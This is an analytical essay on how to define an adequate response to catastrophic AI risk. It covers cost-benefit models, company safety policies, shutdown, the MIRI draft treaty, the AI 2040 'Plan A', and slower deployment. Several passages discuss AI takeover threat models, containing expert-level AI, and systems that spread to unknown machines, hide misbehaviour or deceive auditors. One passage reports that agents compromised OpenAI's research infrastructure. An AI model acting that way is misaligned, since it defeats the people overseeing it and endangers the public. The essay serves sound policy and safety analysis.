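Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk. The elasticity, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of current consumption. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption per person, so v is about 180. With a 1% risk and a cautious elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. On these figures, society should spend about 1.8% of its income on safety.

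That is a rough lower bound, because the risk and the elasticity themselves depend on how much people spend. For the full model, Jones assumes that spending x leaves a risk of

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. (He sets the population to 1, which removes it from the formula.) In his baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves 0.67%.

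| Jones's assumptions | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Because he is unsure of the inputs, he also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%.

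Most of these results give no weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They think democratic governments could not rely on the common appeal to future generations, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Voters can accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis without first agreeing on what they owe to the distant future, which is a real advantage.

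However, this calculation gives odd results as a definition of adequacy. The tolerated risk is now a result of the calculation, so it varies with the circumstances. When Jones doubles the starting risk, the risk he accepts at the end nearly doubles too. If spending is ineffective enough, the best amount to spend is zero. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, this happens if spending a year's GDP removes only a tenth of the removable risk. The whole 1% risk then remains, and doing nothing counts as adequate because no available spending is worth its cost. It may well be right not to waste the money, but few people would call the result an adequate response to the danger.

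The model also assumes that people will develop AI, so it can't show whether waiting would be better. An earlier paper by Jones asked how much existential risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. An essay extending it, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, found that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if society can pause deployment to work on safety and can grow without advanced AI in the meantime. In Jones's baseline, no amount of spending can remove half of the 1% risk, so someone with a ceiling of 0.1% would need a different kind of response.

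Some regulators set an upper limit on risk and also weigh the cost of reducing it. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, however expensive it is to reduce. Between that limit and a lower one, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Regulators still have to choose both limits, but this approach avoids the oddity in Jones's results, because a risk above the upper limit would be unacceptable even if the available measures for reducing it were ineffective.

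### The period covered

A tolerated risk of 1% means little unless the period it covers is specified. A 1% risk of catastrophe every year adds up to about 26% over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 63% over a century. To keep the total over thirty years down to 1%, the annual risk would have to be about one in 3,000.

The invented example gave no period for its risks. Suppose they are annual, and AI systems stay at level 2 for ten years. A medium response leaves a risk of 1% a year, or 9.6% over the decade. Only a strong response, at 0.1% a year, keeps the total below 1%. Two forecasters might both say they tolerate a risk of "1%", but if one means per year and the other means per decade, the first would put the probability of an adequate response at 60% and the second would put it at 10%.

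Multiplying the years together in this way assumes that people learn nothing about next year's risk from surviving this year. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the world is dangerous, with a 10% risk every year, and a 90% chance that it is safe. The risk in the first year is again 1%, but the risk over thirty years is only 9.6%, because each quiet year makes it more likely that the world was safe all along. Forecasters should therefore give the total risk for the whole period rather than leave others to work it out from an annual figure.

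Risk is easier to assess over a short period, but the harm may come after the period ends. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would suit companies' business cycle, but that a group using an AI system to develop a biological weapon might take several years. AI capability will also change over time. A thirty-year total with capability fixed at level 2 applies only if someone has stopped progress there, so a forecast of the actual future has to add up the risks at each level that systems pass through.

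### Surviving to a date or reaching a lasting state

Any period chosen, however long, leaves out the risk that comes after it. In a review of Carlsmith's report, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected to framing the problem around avoiding catastrophe at all. He compared the problem to a board game in which good players think about win conditions, positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, the equivalent is a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely and will stay so. He suggested that a stable intermediate position might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow down, well-behaved AI systems that help police dangerous ones, and a great deal of alignment research.

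Reaching a lasting safe state is harder than surviving to a given date. A society can reach 2070 because the careless developers happened to fail, or because nobody had yet tried the most dangerous design. A lasting state requires that no current or future developer will deploy a system that takes over. Lifland, whose own estimate of catastrophe was several times Carlsmith's, thought that people who imagine one particular system going wrong tend to overlook how many developers have to behave well, and so underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

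Two societies could each face a risk of about 5% over ten years but differ greatly afterward. One faces almost all of that risk in the first two years and is then close to safe. The other faces 0.5% every year indefinitely, so its risk reaches 39% over a century. A definition that covers only ten years treats them alike. The total risk stays small indefinitely only if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough. For example, if the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Jones avoids the issue by assuming the danger arrives once and then disappears, which amounts to assuming that survivors have reached Lifland's lasting state.

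Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would involve too many other issues, including the misuse of well-behaved AI, disappointing outcomes short of catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland partly agreed, but answered that one can ask whether a state is stable without asking whether it is ideal. Another reply is that a temporary response can be very valuable. A three-year halt is not a lasting state, but it might give researchers the time they need to reach one, so defining it as inadequate because it is temporary would ignore its purpose.

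A definition can address most of this by adding a condition on the risk at the end of the period. For example, a response might be adequate if the total risk over thirty years is at most 1% and the annual risk in the final year is below one in 100,000 and falling. That annual risk would be very hard to estimate, but including it at least prevents people from mistaking thirty years of good luck for a solution.

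### "Acceptable" and "adequate" in official and company texts

Governments and companies have published very few figures for the tolerated risk or the time it covers. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitments let companies define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other means, and contain no figure for "intolerable". The European Union's AI Act requires measures against the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models to be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks. Companies write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk under the code of practice published in July 2025 to implement those duties.

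According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, listed the precautions required to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The May 2025 version still committed the company to bring interim risk down "to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards were late. In practice, whatever risk remained with those safeguards in place counted as acceptable.

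Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still current in early December. The company no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. It now promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It may also argue that its systems add little to the danger from everyone else's, but if that argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve. Anthropic has therefore moved from something like a ceiling on risk towards considering marginal risk and weighing costs and benefits. To its credit, it also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

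The main text of the policy is quite precise about capability. One threshold depends on whether AI could replace all of the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost. But the policy describes risk in words rather than numbers. Its recommendations for the whole industry aim to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", and call for a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades its conclusions as "low", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Shlegeris's experience suggests that a phrase like that can cover a wide range of risk levels.

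According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These procedures may make a company's judgement more careful, but a company can follow them whatever level of risk it tolerates.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the limits, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on the public. Until regulators do, a forecaster who takes the meaning of "adequate" from a company's policy is partly predicting what its managers will decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A forecaster could give a 95% probability that they approve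 an assessment but only a 10% probability that the risk is kept below 1%.

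## Shutdown and international restraint as definitions of adequacy

Forecasters can avoid predicting managers' judgements by defining an adequate response as an action that outsiders can observe. Shutdown is the obvious candidate, but people use the word to mean switching off one system after an incident, withdrawing a model from use, or halting the development of more capable models everywhere.

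### The meanings of shutdown

Switching off one system is the easiest response to observe. For example, the operator might end every running copy within two days of a stated incident. As Carlsmith's examples showed, this can be enough if the operator can find every copy, but not if the system has spread to unknown machines or hides its misbehaviour.

Withdrawing a model means that its developer stops running it for anyone and locks away or deletes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An announcement that customers have lost access is only partial evidence of withdrawal, because staff may still be using the model. Withdrawal can be enough while the developer has the only copy of the weights and users can manage without the model, but both conditions may be short-lived. Once a developer has released weights publicly, withdrawing them is close to impossible. Dependence also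 grows with capability. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discusses a scenario in which only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Withdrawing the AI systems that do everyone else's work would then stop most of the economy.

A halt to frontier development means that no developer anywhere starts or continues a training run above a stated size. This can be enough for more dangerous systems than the other shutdowns can handle, because it prevents those systems from existing. But it has to include everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer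 would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A halt can also come too late, because a ban on training does not remove the danger from an existing model that could cause a catastrophe just by running.

### Holding the threshold still

Most responses are meant to keep pace with rising capability, but a halt, or a slower and more controlled rise, changes capability itself. This complicates the definition of adequacy, which takes the capability level C as given and is based on the risk that would remain under a response R. A ban on building level 3 systems, for example, is meant to keep capability below level 3, so it makes little sense to ask whether the ban would be adequate at that level. A forecaster should ask whether such a cap will hold for the whole period, and whether the other measures in place are adequate at the highest level it allows.

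In the invented example, the probability of an adequate response falls from 60% at level 2 to 10% at level 3. If a cap were certain to keep systems at level 2, a medium response would still be adequate and the probability would stay at 60%.

Real caps can fail. If q is the chance that the cap fails during the period, then

total risk = (1 − q) × risk under the cap + q × risk after the cap fails

Suppose that a medium response is in place under the cap, that systems reach level 3 if the cap fails, and that the example's risks are totals for the whole period.

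| Chance that the cap fails | Total risk if the medium response survives | Total risk if no response survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 3% | 25.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% |

A cap with a 50% chance of failing still reduces the risk from 5% to 3% if the other measures survive its failure. But if its failure also ends those measures, the total risk is 25.5%, about five times the risk with a medium response and no cap. If the tolerated risk is 1%, a medium response under the cap leaves no room for the cap to fail. A strong response under the cap, followed by a medium one if the cap fails, would stay within that limit as long as the cap's chance of failing is no more than about 18%.

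A cap can also rise on a schedule. The threshold then moves, but at a pace governments have chosen. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can prepare for the cap that will apply in two years, instead of guessing how far developers will have got by then.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty to postpone artificial superintelligence until people can build it safely. They think this could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

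The draft caps the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Developers could give a model that predates the agreement at most another 10²³ FLOP of training. The draft makes this allowance for older models because between 50 and 100 already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, and the drafters do not think anyone could stop people from using the ones whose weights are public.

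To make the cap enforceable, the draft requires every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared facility within 120 days. A hidden cluster of exactly 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would rather cap capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. They limit computing power instead, as a stand-in that inspectors can measure. The limit is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3, a model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. This leaves some margin for error.

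The conditions for lifting the restrictions are much less exact. They "may include" a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project that the whole world monitors. An Executive Council would decide whether to lift the restrictions. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, but either country could veto its proposals.

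This veto makes it hard to loosen the cap too early, but also hard to tighten it. The head of the technical body could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. If better training methods made the original limit too generous, one government could veto a lasting reduction.

The drafters call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but do not say what chance they would accept. They explain more clearly how adequacy depends on capability. In November 2025, they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that this could change. Once AI can do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's guess that AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026 suggests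 that this point may be near or already past. By the drafters' reasoning, a ban focused on training might no longer be enough.

### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a different proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, who leads the non-profit, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. (Ryan Greenblatt's plans A to E are a separate scheme.) Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the contributors, explains that the story assumes the United States makes only good decisions while other countries pursue their own interests as they normally would.

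In the story, the two governments find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them into licensed data centres and audit each other's centres. They then agree on a capability ceiling, which they raise together. Companies have to publish how they train their models, so other companies and countries catch up. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, monitoring and physical isolation keep these systems contained while the systems do most of the alignment research. People move to superintelligence only when they are very confident that the AI is aligned.

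Plan A therefore caps capability, judged partly through safety cases, in which developers have to argue that a system is safe. Capability tracks the danger more closely than a count of FLOP does, but it leaves the two governments much more to dispute. The year 2040 is also less firm than the title suggests, because the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

No single regulator decides when that condition is met. Each country regulates its own companies and watches those in other countries. If countries disagree, their leaders bargain. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after deployment, which would undermine any safety case based on testing it beforehand. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it in both countries.

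The level of the ceiling is also disputed. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argued that no regulation could control a million AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. In the AI Futures Project's discussion with readers, one of the plan's authors accepts that the pause would have to come at a lower level if containment did not work for expert-level systems. If Cotton-Barratt is right about when the safety tax peaks, Plan A would pause just before that peak.

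Treating Plan A as adequate means tolerating a high risk. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse. That may be a good reason to choose Plan A, but calling it adequate for that reason defines adequacy as the best available option, however much risk remains. The authors put the probability of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Someone who considers such a plan adequate could give the same figure for the probability of an adequate response. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's estimates but tolerates only a 1% risk would have to call Plan A inadequate even if governments adopt it.

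### If the agreement breaks down

Arms control is not an encouraging precedent. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In a reply to Porter, a member of the AI Futures Project put the chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or seriously degrade by 2040 at about 50%, and the chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected by then at around 10%.

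Combining the first of these figures with the authors' 5–20% for adoption gives only a 2.5–10% chance of an agreement that begins and stays largely intact until 2040. A forecast of only whether governments will sign something would leave out whether the agreement lasts. Calling for restraint is easier than signing an agreement. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Neither that capacity nor a proposal like the UK's for an international compact would cap anything by itself.

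Negotiations may fail before there is an agreement to violate. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms China would most want, access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the United States insisted on keeping a decisive lead, China would see the deal as containment. Mowshowitz takes this problem seriously, but notes that many agreements look impossible until the parties sign them.

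Plan A prepares for the deal's collapse by making progress reversible. Kokotajlo says that if governments let chips accumulate during the deal and it then broke down, developers could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power. The plan therefore calls for the destruction of data centres built after the deal, with each government able to threaten the other's. But this would not erase what companies had published, and one commenter worried that a race that began with a few companies might resume with dozens of laboratories that all know how to build the most capable systems.

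*Plan A by AI 2040*, a response to the scenario, argues that enforcement will be weakest at the start but should improve as AI does, and that reliable lie detectors would make the agreement much more stable by making cheating hard to hide. If so, most of the danger of collapse comes in the early years, and an agreement that had survived until 2035 would deserve more confidence than its first-year odds suggest.

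### Algorithmic progress under a cap

A limit on computing power keeps the threshold fixed only if the computing power needed for a given capability stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP run after four years would achieve what would have taken 81 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Soon afterwards, a 10²² FLOP run, which 16 chips could complete in about a week without anyone's permission, would match the largest run originally allowed. To keep capability constant, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

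For this reason, the MIRI draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a small group pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

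Plan A takes almost the opposite approach, requiring companies to share every discovery with their competitors, which gives them less reason to pay for discoveries. Progress should then come mostly from adding chips, which inspectors can count. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers have advanced AI largely by publishing freely, as Google did with the transformer, and wanted penalties for sharing new methods. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's secret research, both governments would learn of any very efficient method and could use it covertly.

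Publishing is not enough to slow the research, as a Plan A co-author reportedly conceded on a podcast, so regulators would have to do most of the slowing. In one sceptical reader's scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper about smoother conversations, and its model turns out to be subtly smarter. America's regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of unrelated complaints. By the time it raises the matter, companies in several countries have copied the method, and the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference.

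This reader thought regulation could at most halve the rate of algorithmic progress. If so, a fixed limit on FLOP would still become less effective over time, and the 10²² run would catch up after about eight years instead of four. That is before Plan A's pause would end, and long before the end of a halt lasting several decades. The story is invented, but it is a good argument for controlling chips and the factories that make them, which governments can at least locate.

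### The dangers of enforcement

Under the MIRI draft, a signatory could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, including in countries that never signed. Such action would be a last resort, and the signatory would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other signatories would agree not to retaliate. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 airstrikes on its nuclear facilities as precedents. But countries outside the agreement would not have agreed to hold back, and one with nuclear weapons might respond very differently from Iran.

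Plan A's threat to destroy data centres has a similar problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical blog post, compares it with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. There is no equally clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts disagree about when one has. A government might also destroy the data centres for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending on them less than its rival's does. The post objects that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. A co-author of the plan replied that the team had left the rules loose on purpose and would gladly adopt a better structure, but still considered the plan a significant improvement on having no agreement. That may be true, but a government asked to expose much of its economy to a rival would reasonably want to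 know the rules first.

The post also warns that governments would be able to inspect almost everything people do with AI, when most of the economy runs on it. Plan A's author answered that surveillance would be even worse under every alternative except a full halt. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft similarly, arguing that without an agreement, control of superintelligence might rest with one to ten people.

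The estimate of remaining risk should include these dangers. If the definition counted only AI takeover as a catastrophe, an airstrike that stopped a training run but started a nuclear war would qualify as an adequate response.

### Delayed benefits

According to Semafor, supporters of faster AI development have criticised Plan A for treating superintelligence as a probable disaster. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told the publication. In his scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and AI cures diseases long before 2040. Under the MIRI draft, society would give up much more. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but nobody could build a more capable general model, possibly for decades.

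Waiting also leaves people exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten argues that, given these dangers, a delay of decades is justified but a delay of centuries is not. Even a delay of decades could exceed a strict limit on catastrophic risk. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI could remove a 0.1% annual risk of some other catastrophe. Waiting thirty years would then expose people to a total risk of about 3%, which exceeds a 1% limit if that limit covers catastrophes of every kind.

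### Whether a fuller halt would be better

In the debate over AI 2040, Plan S (for "shutdown") would stop all further increases in AI capability. The MIRI draft is a detailed version of the same idea. AI 2040 favors its own Plan A, mainly on the expectation that any agreement will eventually collapse. If that happened after ten years of Plan S, the race would resume with alignment still unsolved. This preference is not certain, and one author told readers that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

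One reader suggested that governments could make a halt last by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines those factories need. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to negotiate another. One of the plan's authors found this plausible, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage if nobody else had any. The reader replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years of use anyway. Scher and colleagues also considered removing the chips, but chose to keep them so that people could continue to use today's AI, even though this would give a country that broke the agreement a faster route to superintelligence.

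The other disagreement is about what people would do with the time. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first such systems would be aligned or controllable, and think systems capable enough to solve the problem might be too dangerous to build. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry hoped instead for a century of political progress like Europe's since 1926, after which governments might handle AI more sensibly.

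So Plan S does not always rank above Plan A on a response scale. It leaves less risk if the agreement is likely to last and expert-level AI is hard to contain. But it may leave more risk, despite being stricter, if the agreement is likely to collapse within ten years and expert-level AI can safely help with alignment.

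## Slower deployment and alignment research as definitions of adequacy

A halt and a capability ceiling both restrict what developers may build. Someone who doubts that governments will agree to either might still call a response adequate if people deploy new AI systems more slowly, or if researchers learn to make the systems safe. With slower deployment or alignment research, development continues, so capabilities keep rising and the response has to keep up.

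### What slows down, and by how much

"Slower deployment" can refer to a company's public releases, to the use of AI in critical sectors such as hospitals and power grids, or to a company's internal use of its own systems before release. A forecast about one is little help in predicting the others. For example, a company might keep a model from customers for six months while its engineers use it all day, and a hospital might refuse to buy a model that its patients already consult at home.

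A fixed delay is also different from a slower pace. If capabilities double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years. If every release comes six months late, the public will by then have systems only about 23 times as capable as those at the start. Legislators gain those six months only once, because public capability still doubles every four months. If developers instead halved their pace, capabilities would grow 8-fold in two years, and legislators would have twice as long to prepare for each later doubling.

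*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends staged release, in which a company gives more people access to a system at each stage. This lets outsiders watch how a limited group uses the system and gives everyone else time to prepare. As a definition of adequacy, staged release needs numbers, such as how many users each stage allows and how long each stage lasts. It also covers only systems that a company intends to release.

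### Systems in use inside the company

Suppose in the invented example the public has level 2 systems, a medium response is in place and the tolerated risk is 1%. If only public systems count, the response is adequate. But suppose the developer is also using a level 3 system internally, and the medium response consists of product licensing rules, which do not cover internal use. The risk at level 3 with no response is 50%. If a tenth of that comes from internal use, then internal use adds five percentage points of risk, five times the tolerated total.

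Developers' internal use of AI systems could easily be a large part of the danger. A system that does AI research works on the same computers that train its successors, few outsiders can observe it, and its work may bring the next capability level closer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows how quickly this kind of use has grown. At the start of the year, the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the humans'. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the ratio as three days of "research output" for each human day, but the ratio measures the agents' running time,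 not their output. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even the higher estimates based on these figures are well below what some people expected. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. OpenAI's August ratio amounts to roughly a fourfold increase, and only if an agent's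 hour is worth as much as a researcher's.

Slowing internal use is hard to define. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI restricted its training systems. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on its new Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI therefore slowed work on its most worrying model but hardly slowed its training work as a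 whole, so a forecaster's correct answer would depend on which of the two they were asked to predict.

A limit on agents' running time has a similar weakness, since a better agent does more in an hour. Restrictions on what agents may do might be more useful, such as forbidding them to change training code without a person's approval. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* makes the economic case for strict rules on a few tasks. If the riskiest 0.1% of an AI system's actions cost 100 times as much because of extra safeguards, the total cost rises by only about 10%. The post's examples of critical tasks include developing frontier models, but if research made up 5% of a company's AI use and all of it needed such safeguards, the total cost would be about six times as high. The company would have to confine the danger to a few steps, and according to the post, this fails if risk is spread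 widely across tasks.

Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A company that responded by delaying a product would slow deployment in one sense without slowing its own research.

### The case for ordinary institutions

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deployment outside the AI companies may already be slow enough. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. If they are right, an adequate response might rely mostly on the institutions that already deal with dangerous products, with better information and more expertise.

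"AI as Normal Technology" finds its best evidence for slow adoption in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used modern methods such as transformers. Caution is a major reason, and failures like that of a sepsis prediction tool give hospitals cause to wait. The tool, built by the medical software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

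Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of improvement depended on driving safely on real roads. The careful companies also did better commercially. Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and then closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes. Regulators did not have to predict every failure, because much of the pressure on companies to be safe came from the threat of losing their licences.

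Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same process to catch most misaligned systems. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. People would give a system important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important ones. Deception complicates this, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an engineering problem and note that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They would add monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They also want stronger defences outside the AI itself, such as email filters that stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

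The essay argues that risk depends mainly on how people use AI, so faster progress in the laboratory does not raise the adequacy threshold much unless hospitals, banks and governments hand over decisions to AI equally fast. This is a serious reason to question any threshold based only on a capability score. However, the essay leaves out military AI, where competition between countries might overcome institutional caution.

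Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that the right response under one view may be harmful under the other. Releasing powerful models openly would help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much control, but it could make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. They recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections. They would pursue open release cautiously and be ready to change course.

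### Reducing harm at a given capability level

Bernardi and colleagues provide a way to work out what ordinary institutions can contribute. They distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist, or who has them, from "adaptation", which reduces the expected harm from a capability that people already have. In the notation of the adequacy threshold, adaptation lowers the remaining risk r(C, R) without changing C.

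"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into use, initial harm and wider impact, and matches these with three kinds of adaptation, which are avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff to recognise the emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in and sells the files to a foreign government, false documents the company planted among them may remedy some of the damage.

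They apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better or more cheaply. Governments could avoid this by barring AI from certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, as they do with new medicines. Human approval and audits would be defences. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a company, much as competition authorities break up corporate arrangements that hurt consumers.

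Suppose avoidance, defence and remedy each let through a third of the danger that reaches them. At level 2 in the invented example, they would together cut the 10% risk to a twenty-seventh of its size, or about 0.4%, which is adequate if the tolerated risk is 1%. But nobody can remedy human extinction, and avoidance and defence alone would leave a ninth of the 10% risk, or about 1.1%, which is slightly too high. Both calculations assume that the layers fail independently, but a system that can deceive an auditor may also be able to deceive the person whose approval it needs.

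Adaptation also takes time, because people have to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check whether it worked, and then start again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. They point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Some of the damage might be irreversible.

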